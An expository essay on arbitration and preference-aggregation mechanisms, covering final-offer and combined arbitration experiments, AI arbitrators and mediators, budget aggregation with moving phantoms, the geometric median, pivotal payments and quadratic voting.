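Awards near the midpoint don't prove that arbitrators aim for it. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, cites Henry Farber's 1981 argument that the parties may place their offers on either side of the award they expect. If both expect about 50 and ask for 40 and 60, the award will be close to the midpoint even if the arbitrator never looks at the offers.

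Hypothetical cases get around this problem because the researchers write both the facts and the offers. Farber and Bazerman asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 such cases. The results suggested that conventional awards depended partly on the offers and partly on what the arbitrator thought the facts justified. When the arbitrators had to choose one of the two offers, they chose the one closer to the award they considered appropriate. Their idea of an appropriate award was much the same under both procedures.

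Ashenfelter and Bloom (1984), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion from police pay disputes in New Jersey. They found that arbitrators who had to pick one side's offer were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional cases, even though unions won a high proportion of the disputes decided this way. If so, the unions must have won often because their offers were closer to what the arbitrators thought fair.

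*Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* (Bloom, 1986) provides the main contrary evidence. Bloom found that conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference, with almost no sign that they systematically took the facts into account. But much of the variation in awards remained unexplained, and Bloom cautions that the finding describes the system as a whole. If arbitrators disagree about what a given fact implies, their responses can cancel out on average, leaving only the influence of the offers visible.

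These studies disagree about how much weight the offers get. But Bloom finds that the offers get some weight, as do Farber and Bazerman, and any weight is enough to reward exaggeration.

### The chilling effect

If the award depends partly on the midpoint between the two parties' positions, a party that makes a concession during negotiations can get a worse award if the talks fail. For example, if the midpoint has a weight of 0.5, a party that lowers its demand from 80 to 60 loses 5 points of the award. Critics of conventional arbitration argue that parties therefore hold back concessions and settle less often, which they call the *chilling effect*.

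Experiments do find more disputes when arbitration is available, but splitting the difference can't be the only reason. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, had pairs of students divide 100 chips in each of 12 rounds. If a pair failed to agree, both students got nothing in 25 of the pairs, while in another 25 an arbitrator gave each student 45 chips on average. The awards were drawn at random, regardless of the offers, so nobody could improve an award by holding out.

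| | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 18% | 7% |
| Arbitration | 37% | 22% |

Pairs with arbitration also learned more slowly. Each past dispute reduced the gap between a pair's opening offers by about 9 chips without arbitration, but by only about 2 with it. Students with arbitration lost less by disagreeing, so they had less reason to learn how to avoid it.

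Negotiations with arbitration had more disputes but wasted less. A dispute destroyed all 100 chips without arbitration and only about 10 with it, so in the last six rounds the average loss per negotiation was nearly 7 chips without arbitration and about 2 with it. The stronger objection to frequent arbitration is that the parties often know things the arbitrator doesn't. Bolton and Katok give the example of a wage schedule with several levels. A good award requires detailed information about what each side values, and each side has strategic reasons to withhold it.

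### Choosing one offer whole

In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed *final-offer arbitration*, in which the arbitrator must choose one party's offer without changing it. If the arbitrator thinks 52 is fair and the offers are 40 and 60, the award is 60, because it is closer to 52. If the high party had asked for 90, the award would have been 40.

*An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) lists some uses of final-offer arbitration. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s, and a US federal law has applied it since 2022 to certain medical bills from providers outside a patient's insurance network. According to the National Academy of Arbitrators, a 1977 New Jersey law let police and firefighters' unions and their employers choose almost any procedure, and imposed final-offer arbitration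 if they couldn't agree on one.

Stevens hoped that the risk of losing outright would push the offers together. Farber showed in 1980 that it should do so only up to a point, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out the conditions for an equilibrium. Suppose neither party knows the arbitrator's view z, but both know its probability distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that z is below x, and f(x) the density at x. The arbitrator chooses the low offer if z is below the midpoint m = (a + b)/2, so the expected award is

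a × F(m) + b × (1 − F(m))

Raising b by a small amount has two effects. The high party gets more if it wins, which has a probability of 1 − F(m). But the midpoint rises by half as much as the offer, so the party loses a little more often, and each loss costs it b − a. At the best offer these effects balance:

1 − F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

The low party wants the expected award to be as low as possible, and the same reasoning gives

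F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

The right-hand sides are equal, so F(m) must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the arbitrator's possible views, and the gap between the offers is

b − a = 1/f(m)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the centre is 1/(σ√(2π)). The gap between the offers is then σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ, and each offer lies about 1.25σ from the centre. This matches Dickinson's equilibrium offers of 425 and 575 for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60.

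With a centre of 50 and σ = 10, the offers are about 37.5 and 62.5. The table shows what happens if the low party offers 37.5 and the high party offers something other than 62.5.

| High party's offer | Chance of winning | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 65% | 48.8 |
| 62.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 75 | 27% | 47.5 |
| 100 | 3% | 39.4 |

The first row also suggests how the New Jersey unions could win most of their cases without favouritism. A cautious party can win more often by asking for less, though it gives up some of the expected award.

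The parties in this derivation want as much or as little as possible, but final-offer arbitration discourages exaggeration better when the parties have moderate ideal points. Suppose one party wants 40, the other wants 60, and each party's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. If the party at 60 asks for more than 60, it wins less often and gets a worse outcome when it does win. If it asks for less, it loses more from the worse offer than it gains from the higher chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to the party at 40, so honest offers of 40 and 60 are an equilibrium. Under a pure midpoint rule, the same two parties would report 0 and 100.

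Parties that want 10 and 90 would still offer about 37.5 and 62.5. Final-offer arbitration is therefore not strategyproof, but here the false reports are more moderate than what the parties want. An AI using this method couldn't tell a party that wants 62.5 from one that wants 90.

Final-offer arbitration also adds risk. In equilibrium the award is 12.5 points above or below the centre, while a conventional arbitrator who ignored the offers would make awards with a standard deviation of 10. The final-offer award also differs by about 6.6 points on average from what the arbitrator thinks is fair in that case.

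### Settlement under final-offer arbitration

Risk might be useful if it encourages the parties to settle. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992). Pairs of subjects bargained over how to divide a sum of money, changing their demands until they agreed or ran out of time. They bargained first without arbitration, losing the whole sum if they failed to agree, and then with it. A random draw stood in for the arbitrator's view, and the researchers used the same distribution for different arbitration procedures to keep the underlying uncertainty the same.

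Disputes were much rarer without arbitration, and Bolton and Katok describe the difference as similar in size to the one they found. Under conventional arbitration, disputes were less common when awards varied more, as expected if people dislike risk. But the final-offer procedure didn't reduce disputes. Dorobiala and colleagues put its dispute rate 10 percentage points higher than that of conventional arbitration with the same distribution of views.

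Dickinson identifies a flaw in this comparison. Subjects in the conventional version saw 100 past draws of the arbitrator's view, while those in the final-offer version saw past pairs of offers and which one had won. The final-offer group may have thought the arbitrator more predictable, which could have made them less afraid of a dispute.

Dickinson therefore gave everyone the same list of 100 draws. His 48 pairs of students bargained for five rounds under each procedure. Disputes were again more common under final-offer arbitration, but the evidence for a difference was weaker, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for each pair's history and characteristics.

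He suggests that over-optimism explains the extra disputes. In related experiments, the two sides saw similar lists of past draws with a true mean of 500, yet the side that wanted a low number expected 466 on average and the side that wanted a high number expected 524. No settlement can satisfy both expectations, so optimism can explain why people go to arbitration. It is less clear that optimism explains why they prefer final-offer arbitration. Dickinson reports that offers in these experiments were about 2.5σ apart on average. At that distance, with σ = 60, a party that wanted a high number and was this optimistic would expect nearly the same result from final-offer arbitration (about 523) as from conventional arbitration (524).

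Two other experiments are more favourable to final-offer arbitration. In *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, Kritikos found disputes in about 10 percent of negotiations without arbitration and a third of those with conventional arbitration. With final-offer arbitration, disputes were only slightly more common than with no arbitration, and equal splits became much more common, rising to 80 percent.

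Dorobiala and colleagues found that the timing of the offers affected how common disputes were. In most earlier experiments, people negotiated first and submitted final offers only if the talks failed. The default rules of the American Arbitration Association instead have the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to negotiate afterwards. In an experiment where one side knew more about the case than the other, the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was 15 percentage points higher than under conventional arbitration when offers came after the negotiation. When offers came first, it was 4 points lower, and Dorobiala and colleagues treat those two rates as roughly equal. An AI that runs final-offer arbitration should therefore probably show each side the other's offer and let them talk before it decides.

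### Variants meant to draw the offers together

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, a 1986 paper by Brams and Merrill, proposes *combined arbitration*. If the settlement the arbitrator considers fair lies between the two offers, the arbitrator chooses the closer offer. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator imposes that settlement instead. In theory, both offers converge on the median of the settlements the arbitrator might consider fair, as long as their distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

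The reason is that the high party no longer has to ask for a high award to get one. If the arbitrator's view is 70, a high party that offered 55 still gets 70. So it can lower its offer to win more of the cases in the middle, and the low party can raise its offer for the same reason.

This didn't happen in Dickinson's experiment. Offers did not differ significantly from those under final-offer arbitration, and disputes were at least as common. This may be because the incentive is weak. With a centre of 50, σ = 10 and offers of 37.5 and 62.5, the high party does best by lowering its offer to about 56, but this raises its expected award by only 0.3 points.

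The failure also casts doubt on the apparent success of the 2.5σ prediction. Dickinson finds that average offers hardly differ between procedures, even though the theory predicts a wide gap between the two parties' offers under one procedure and no gap under another. People may be choosing offers by some simpler rule that happens to result in a gap of about 2.5σ.

In another variant, each side submits a main offer and a second offer, and the second offers should converge. In the laboratory, this variant had about the same dispute rates as conventional arbitration.

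### An AI as the arbitrator

A designer can measure how much an AI arbitrator splits the difference much more easily than researchers could with people. The designer can give the AI the same facts many times, first with offers of 40 and 60 and then with offers of 40 and 100. This raises the midpoint by 20, so if the average award rises by 4, the weight on the midpoint is about 0.2. The designer can also remove that weight by having the AI form its view from the facts before it receives the offers, but this works only if the statements of fact don't reveal the offers.

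The parties should make closer final offers when the AI's view is easy to predict. If σ is 2 instead of 10, the equilibrium offers are about 47.5 and 52.5. But the parties are then mostly basing their offers on what they expect the AI to think, so their agreement is not much evidence that the outcome is fair.

Parties with access to the same model can also test it privately by submitting a description of the case repeatedly until they know its usual view and how much it varies. If only one side does this, it has an advantage. Suppose σ is really 2, but the low party believes it is 10 and offers 37.5. A high party that knows the truth can offer 57.5, win about 89 percent of the time and expect an award of 55.4 instead of 50.

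The advantage may disappear if both sides do it. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied 18 years of final-offer arbitration in New Jersey. They found that parties did significantly better when they hired an expert such as a lawyer, but the gain vanished when the other side hired one too, so both paid for help that left them no better off. An AI service could avoid some of this expense by giving both sides the same access to practice.

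Practice runs may not bring the parties' expectations closer together. Each side would probably test the AI on its own account of the dispute and could get a different forecast. Testing also shows which wording moves the AI's view, so a party may exaggerate the facts instead of its offer. Final-offer arbitration gives little protection against that. With offers of 37.5 and 62.5 and σ = 10, a party that shifts the AI's view by 5 points raises its expected award by about 4.8.

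Bolton and Katok explain that the parties to a dispute usually have a say in who arbitrates, so they veto anyone with a known bias, and the remaining human arbitrators are roughly interchangeable. If a platform sends every case to one AI model, a party that knows the model is biased against it can't choose another arbitrator.

The laboratory results also suggest that people would use an AI arbitrator often. Disputes become more common when they cost less and when the award is less uncertain, and an AI could reduce both the cost and the uncertainty. Frequent use matters most if the parties could have found a better settlement themselves.

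An AI can also help the parties settle without imposing an outcome. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied 164 people who each played an online seller arguing with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, over a refund, negative reviews and apologies. Each dispute had either no mediator, a human mediator recruited online without professional training, or an AI mediator based on GPT-5. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for changing a review, at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators.

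Someone walked away in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human mediator, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI seemed to help them reach deals worth more in total than human mediators did, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

The mediators could see how many points out of 100 each side had assigned to each issue. The sellers' bonuses depended on the priorities they had stated, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a party misstates its priorities to get a more favourable proposal.

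## Compromises over several issues at once

The simplest way to settle several issues with a median is to take the median on each issue separately. Suppose the five parties in the running example want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on one issue and, in the same order, 70, 20, 90, 40 and 10 on another. The medians are 25 and 40, so the AI chooses that combination, although no party asked for it.

This *issue-by-issue median* is strategyproof if the AI can carry out any combination of outcomes and the parties' preferences are single-peaked on each issue and *separable*. Preferences are separable if what a party wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another. Under these conditions, a party's report on one issue can't affect the outcome of another, so each issue works like a separate median vote. The designer can add different phantoms for different issues.

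In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, a 1981 working paper published in a journal in 1983, Border and Jordan prove that if preferences are separable, every strategyproof rule that gives a unanimous group what it wants consists of a separate rule for each issue. They call these single-issue rules uncompromising and note that they do not work by "splitting the difference". Their result covers scales without endpoints. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended the approach to bounded scales in 1993, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019).

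Separability often fails in practice. Suppose a town is setting the spending on a bridge and on the road that leads to it. One party wants 60 for each, but if the bridge gets less, it wants less for the road too. With x for the bridge and y for the road, its loss is

(x − 60)² + (y − 60)² − (x − 60)(y − 60)

The other two parties report 30 and 40 for the bridge, and 20 and 90 for the road. If the first party is honest, the medians are 40 and 60, and its loss is 400. If it reports 50 for the road, the medians are 40 and 50, and its loss falls to 300.

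Border and Jordan prove that once preferences can be linked even slightly in this way, only a dictatorship is strategyproof and respects unanimity. But the gain from lying may be tiny when the link is weak. If the last term in the formula had a tenth of its current weight, the best lie about the road would reduce the loss only from 400 to 399.

### When the medians don't add up

The shares of a budget have to add up to 100 percent, so the AI can't carry out every combination. Suppose three parties each want the whole budget spent on a different project. Each project then gets reports of 0, 0 and 100, so all three medians are 0 and the AI spends nothing. The medians can also add up to more than 100 percent. If the parties report 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, each median is 50 and the total is 150. Averages always add up to 100, but they reward exaggeration here too.

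Scaling the medians to add up to 100 doesn't solve the problem, because it can't help when they are all 0 and it rewards lying in some other cases. Suppose one party wants 40/60/0 and the others report 60/0/40 and 0/40/60. If the first party reports honestly, the medians are all 40, and the AI scales them down to 33.3 each. If it reports 60/40/0 instead, the medians are 60, 40 and 40, and the scaled shares are 42.9, 28.6 and 28.6. The party's distance from its ideal budget, added up over the projects, falls from 66.7 to 62.9 points.

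Freeman and colleagues instead let the phantoms move. With n parties, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put n + 1 phantoms at 0 on every project.
2. Raise the phantoms gradually, keeping them at the same positions on every project, and recalculate the medians of the reports and phantoms.
3. Stop when the medians add up to 100.

The medians rise continuously from 0 to 100 each, so their total must pass through 100. In a version called *independent markets*, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, and t rises until the budget balances. (The name comes from an equivalent calculation in which the shares are market prices.)

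When three parties each want a different project, the seven numbers for each project are the reports 0, 0 and 100 and the phantoms 0, t, 2t and 3t. Their median is t, so the medians for the three projects add up to 3t. The phantoms stop when t is 33.3, so each project gets a third of the budget.

If each party wants the whole budget spent on a single project, each project gets a share of the budget equal to the share of parties that want it. Freeman and colleagues call this *proportionality*. With two projects, the rule is the same as a median with evenly spaced phantoms.

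Freeman and colleagues prove that a party can't gain by using a false report to change where the phantoms stop, provided that it cares about its total distance from its ideal budget. If the phantoms stayed where they were under honest reporting, the lie could only move each median away from what the party wants. If the medians moved by 6 points in total, the party would lose 6 points. The phantoms then have to move to rebalance the budget, but this changes the medians by at most 6 points in total, so the party can't win back more than it lost. In the example where scaling rewarded a lie, the independent markets mechanism gives each project 33.3 whether the party lies or not.

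Independent markets also matches the outcome of a strategic game. Suppose each party gives each project between 0 and 1 credit, and the AI divides the budget in proportion to each project's total credits. In equilibrium, parties give a full credit to each project they think gets too little and nothing to those they think get too much. Freeman and colleagues prove that the resulting budget is always the one that independent markets produces from honest reports. For example, if three parties want percentage splits of 0/50/50, 50/50/0 and 90/0/10, both methods give 40/40/20.

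### What moving phantoms give up

The independent markets rule can choose a budget when another would be better for everyone. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three projects, in which one party wants 80/20/0 and the other wants 80/0/20. The rule produces 60/20/20, even though both parties want 80 for the first project. Each party is then 40 points from its ideal budget, but would be 20 points away with 80/10/10.

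Changing the highest and lowest phantoms can keep each share within the range that the parties asked for, but another budget may still be better for everyone. Only one moving-phantom rule, the *utilitarian* rule, prevents this in general. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes how it moves its phantoms to the top one after another, whereas the independent markets rule moves them together. Like the plain median, the utilitarian rule minimises the parties' total distance from the outcome but can leave a large minority with nothing.

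Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that with at least three parties and three projects, no rule can be strategyproof, proportional and efficient. A rule is efficient if it never chooses a budget when another would be better for some party and worse for none. Like Freeman and colleagues' proof, theirs assumes that each party judges a budget by its total distance from the one it prefers.

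Strategyproof rules also can't stay close to the average. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found strategyproof rules that don't use moving phantoms, but their worst cases are no better. They consider rules that treat all parties alike, treat all projects alike and don't jump when a report changes slightly. With m projects, some sets of reports force every such strategyproof rule to miss the average on some project by at least

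100 × (m − 1) / (2m)

points. That is 25 points with two projects and 33 with three.

The assumption about total distance also matters. Brandt and colleagues point out that by this measure, someone who wants to divide conference time 10/40/50 between three countries would be fairly happy with 0/45/55, which gives the first country no time. They suggest that such a person may care more about the smallest fraction of its intended share that any country receives.

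Parties that judge budgets this way can manipulate independent markets. In the two-party example, the party that wants 80/20/0 gets 60/20/20 if it reports honestly, so the first project receives 75 percent of what the party intended. If it reports 82/18/0, the outcome is 62/18/20, and the first project receives 77.5 percent, which is still the smallest fraction for any project. The total distance between the outcome and the budget the party wants is 40 points either way, so a party that cares about distance gains nothing from this misreport.

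For parties that care about the smallest fraction, Brandt and colleagues recommend choosing the budget that maximises the product of the parties' smallest fractions. This rule is strategyproof for these parties, and no other budget is better for all of them. In the same example it gives 66.7/16.7/16.7. A designer therefore has to decide how people are likely to judge a budget before choosing a strategyproof rule.

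### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. With only one issue, it is the ordinary median. With three parties that each want a different project, it gives each project a third of the budget. It is always a weighted average of the reports, so it never needs moving phantoms to balance a budget. Developers of machine-learning systems use it to combine contributions from many users when some may be malicious.

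Each party in effect pulls the outcome towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is. A more distant report in the same direction therefore has no extra effect, but a party can still gain by reporting a point in a different direction. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three parties in which a party that reports honestly ends up almost 1.15 times as far from its ideal point as it would with its best lie.

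They also prove that no limit on this ratio holds for all possible reports. But a party can gain a lot only if its ideal point is in a very particular place, so they expect strong incentives to lie to be uncommon.

For large groups, they prove a limit that depends on how polarised the issues are. They illustrate it with two issues, one much more polarised than the other. Moving away from the geometric median raises the average distance to the reports less sharply along the polarised issue than along the other. Let X² be the ratio between the two rates of curvature, and let Y be how many times as heavily a party weighs the polarised issue. The most that a lie can gain is then

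(XY + 1/(XY)) / 2 − 1

where a gain of 25 percent means that honesty leaves the party 1.25 times as far from its ideal point, by its own weighting, as its best lie would.

| X | Y | Largest gain in a large group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally polarised) | 1 (equal weights) | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 113% |
| 2 | ½ | 0% |

The limit is worst for a party that cares most about the polarised issue, which probably describes many people in a real dispute. (The full theorem assumes at least five issues and reports drawn independently from the same distribution.)

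Lying can also make polarisation worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that a party's best lie moves its report towards the line along which the other reports are already spread. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to lie grows. The researchers suggest that parties could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one.

As a remedy, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a *skewed* geometric median, which first rescales the issues so that parties pull less strongly on polarised ones. With the right rescaling, a party in a large group has almost nothing to gain by lying. But the right rescaling depends on how that party weighs the issues, so one rescaling may not suit parties that weigh them differently. The researchers also leave open whether the right rescaling always exists and how to calculate it.

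El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median on each issue separately resists lying better than the geometric median does. The geometric median is more useful when the separate medians might produce an impossible combination.

### Judgments that contradict each other

The issue-by-issue median can also be inconsistent when parties estimate facts. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

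| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the medians are not, because 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates causes the same problem in this example.

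An AI could take the medians for productivity and workers and calculate GDP from them. This makes the answers consistent but gives the experts a reason to lie. Expert 1 thinks GDP is 2,900 billion, so they consider the calculated figure of 2,756 billion too low. If they report 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, the median number of workers rises to 27.4 million and the calculated GDP to about 2,904 billion.

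Dietrich and List prove that this weakness is general. If a rule accepts any consistent set of estimates, and its answer on one issue depends on reports about another, someone can sometimes move that answer towards their own view by misreporting their estimate on the other issue. So a rule that nobody can manipulate has to treat issues separately, which can produce contradictions.

They conclude that no rule can always avoid both problems while treating the experts equally and not favouring one set of estimates over another. This result applies whenever three or more values can contradict each other even though no smaller set of them does, as in the GDP example.

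A budget for three projects is linked in the same way, yet moving phantoms are strategyproof. The results are compatible because Dietrich and List use a stricter standard. They consider a rule manipulable if a party can move any single issue in its direction, even if it loses just as much on the others. For example, when the party that wants 80/20/0 reports 82/18/0, it gains 2 points on the first project and loses 2 on the second. Dietrich and List count this as manipulation, but Freeman and colleagues do not.

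Contradictions may become rare in large groups. Dietrich and List show that if experts judge independently and are competent enough on every issue, the medians approach the true values, which are consistent with each other. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. The result also doesn't apply to preferences, which have no true values for the medians to approach.

The issue-by-issue median works well for some linked questions. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) considers people who each report a range of acceptable values. In his example, the ranges are 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. The median lower end is 2 and the median upper end is 5, so the group's range is 2 to 5. The median lower end can never exceed the median upper end, because each person's lower end is below their upper end.

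A majority vote on each value would accept those between 2 and 3 and those between 4 and 5, but reject those between 3 and 4. Taking the median of each end of the range avoids that gap and is strategyproof if people prefer a range whose ends are both closer to their own. Miller suggests that a developer could use such rules to judge whether a language model's answers lean too far to the political left or right.

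### Demands made to be traded away

Dietrich and List's result also helps explain why negotiators sometimes ask for things they don't want. If an AI rewards a concession on one issue with a better outcome on another, a party can invent a demand in order to give it up.

Suppose a buyer wants a price of 20 and a supplier wants 80, on a scale from 0 to 100. The supplier also wants a delivery date of 50 on a similar scale, and the buyer doesn't care about the date. The AI gives the supplier that date, then sets the price so that both sides concede the same total number of points. If the buyer honestly accepts the date, the price is 50.

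If the buyer claims to want a date of 100, the AI counts accepting 50 as a concession of 50 points. It therefore lowers the price to 25, where it counts 55 points conceded by each side. The buyer's are 5 on price and 50 on delivery, and the supplier's are all on price. The supplier thus accepts a lower price in return for a concession that was no loss to the buyer. In general, each point of false disagreement about the date lowers the price by half a point.

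The buyer takes a risk, because the AI might grant the false demand. If it sets the date at 100, the supplier has conceded 50 points on delivery, so the price rises to 75. If the AI tossed a fair coin to decide which side got its date, the price would average 50, and a buyer that cared only about the average price would gain nothing by inventing a demand. But if the AI always lets the supplier choose the date, perhaps because the supplier has a factory to schedule, the buyer can lie without that risk.

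A party can also hide a demand that another party will support. Freeman and colleagues give an example using an older rule in which each party has one sum of money to spend across all the projects. One party wants to divide the budget 0/50/50 among three projects, and the other wants 50/50/0. If both report honestly, each project gets 33.3. If the first party instead reports 0/0/100, leaving the other to support the second project, the outcome is 25/25/50. The first party's total distance from its ideal budget falls from 66.7 to 50 points.

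Settling each issue separately makes invented demands useless, because a report about delivery can't affect the price. But it also rules out trades that would help both sides. Suppose the buyer wants a price of 20 and a date of 100, while the supplier wants a price of 80 and a date of 0. If the AI uses a median with a phantom at 50 on each issue, the outcome is 50 on both. But if the buyer cares mainly about price and the supplier mainly about delivery, both would prefer a price of 20 and a date of 0.

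The AI mediator in Hale and Gratch's refund disputes could look for trades like this because it had each side's stated priorities. An AI that has only the positions can't distinguish a buyer who wants the later date from one who asks for it only to concede it later.

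## When parties report how much they care

An AI can look for trades between issues only if it knows how much each party cares about each one, and parties have a reason to overstate that too. The simplest case is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose three housemates ask an AI whether they should get a dog. Two would quite like one and the third is allergic, so their true values for getting one are +1, +1 and −5. These add up to −3, so an AI that knew the true values and decided by the total would say no.

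Now suppose the AI has to ask the housemates how much they care, and accepts any number from −10 to +10. As with the scores for two restaurants, each housemate does best by reporting an extreme. The first two report +10, the third reports −10, and the sum is +10, so the majority gets its dog, just as it would in a simple vote. A wider scale doesn't help, because the housemates would still report the extremes. On a scale from −100 to +100, the sum would be +100.

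Large elections with many candidates have a similar problem. In *Overstating*, Nuñez and Laslier (2010) find that strategic voters who can express intensity overstate it in equilibrium, and that different voting rules then have the same equilibria. According to *Preference Intensity Representation*, two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if their most extreme ballots match. Letting voters give grades between 0 and 10, instead of only 0 or 10, may therefore make no difference. Neither result carries over to small electorates, but with only two options the incentive to report the maximum doesn't depend on the size of the group.

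Parties will report modest values only if larger ones cost them something.

### Charging for the effect on others

Under a *pivotal payment*, also called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party pays for the loss its report imposes on the others. For each party, the AI works out what it would have decided from the other reports alone. If the party's report changes the decision, the party pays the amount by which the others are worse off. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

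Without the allergic housemate's report, the other two reports add up to +2 and the answer is yes. The allergic housemate's report changes the answer to no, which leaves the other two worse off by a total of 2, so the allergic housemate pays 2. The other two pay nothing, because the answer would still be no if either one's report were left out.

The third housemate would pay 2 for any report below −2, so reporting −10 gains nothing. A report above −2 would save the 2 but bring in a dog that leaves this person worse off by 5. If the first housemate reported +10, the household would get the dog, leaving the others worse off by 4 in total. The first housemate would have to pay that 4 for a dog worth 1 to them.

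The same reasoning works for any group. Let v be a party's true value for a yes and S the sum of the other reports. After the payment, the party is left with

- v + S − max(S, 0) if the answer is yes
- −max(S, 0) if the answer is no

The party can't affect the term max(S, 0), so it prefers a yes exactly when v + S is above zero. If the party reports honestly, the AI says yes in exactly those cases, so an honest report is always a best reply.

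Payments can make the average rule strategyproof. In the running example, suppose each party would pay 1 cent to reduce its squared distance from the outcome by 1. A party that reports p then pays (p − m)²/(n − 1) cents, where m is the average of the reports and n is the number of parties. If the party at 25 is honest, the outcome is 39, and it loses 196 cents from distance and pays 49, for a total of 245. If it reports 0, the outcome is 34, and it loses only 81 cents from distance but pays 289, for a total of 370. The AI therefore gets the true average, 39, which no median with phantoms could deliver. If parties differ in how much they would pay to reduce their squared distance by 1, the AI also has to ask about that and base the payments on both answers.

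The money has to leave the group, though, because otherwise housemates could gain by exaggerating. Suppose the AI split the third housemate's payment equally between the other two. If the first housemate then reported +2 instead of +1, the payment would rise from 2 to 3 and the first housemate's share from 1 to 1.5.

The group can lose more by sending the money away than it gains from the better decision. If the values were +1, +1 and −3, the AI would decide against the dog and collect 2, leaving the group 2 worse off than if nothing had happened. A majority vote for the dog would have left it only 1 worse off. Drexl and Kleiner compare the total welfare produced by plausible ways for a group to decide on a proposal, and find that majority voting is optimal in their model.

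Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical. Parties can also defeat it by coordinating. For many uses, the most basic objection is that the AI measures intensity by willingness to pay, so a rich party's mild preference can outweigh a poor party's urgent one.

### Quadratic voting

Under *quadratic voting*, parties buy votes for or against a proposal, and the price is the square of the number bought. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the nth vote adds 2n − 1 to the total.

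Suppose the dog is worth $20 to each of the first two housemates and would cost the third $100. Each believes that every vote they buy has a 10 percent chance of changing the result. Someone with $v at stake who buys x votes expects to gain 0.1 × v × x dollars and pays x² dollars. The gain minus the payment is largest when x is v/20, so the first two buy one vote each and the third buys five. The vote goes against the dog, five to two, and the three pay $1, $1 and $25.

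Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain that only a quadratic price makes the cost of one more vote proportional to the number already bought. That is why people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. At a flat $1 per vote, all three housemates in the example would value each vote at more than its price, so each would buy as many as they could afford. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, the third housemate would buy only about 2.2 times as many as each of the others. Three supporters with $60 at stake between them could then outvote someone with $100 at stake.

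All this assumes that everyone has the same idea of how much a vote matters. If the third housemate thought each vote had only a 2 percent chance of changing the result, they would buy one vote and lose. In a small group, people can also try to guess each other's purchases. If the first two expect the third to buy five votes, they have little reason to spend their dollar, and then the third needs only one vote. Quadratic voting is therefore a poor fit for three housemates.

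In a 2014 working paper, Lalley and Weyl show that, under standard conditions, the method leads to efficient decisions in large populations. It can also return the money to participants in almost any way, so it avoids the waste of pivotal payments. But in a large population, one vote is very unlikely to change the result. If the chance were one in a million, a person with $100 at stake would do best to buy 0.00005 votes. Anyone who buys a whole vote presumably has another motive, such as wanting to express a view, and that motive may not grow in proportion to their stake.

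Wealth also affects how many votes people buy. Someone to whom a dollar means a tenth as much buys ten times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. MEDLab's summary of the method includes two remedies: giving everyone the same number of credits, and redistributing what people spend for use in future ballots. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Quadratic voting and the public good*, trace the method to 1970s work by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard and to work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser.

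### A fixed budget of points

If everyone gets the same number of credits and can't use them for anything but voting, wealth no longer matters. But then a party's only reason to hold back votes is to save credits for other decisions, and with a single decision that reason disappears. If each housemate has 26 credits to spend on the dog alone, each buys five votes, and the dog wins ten to five.

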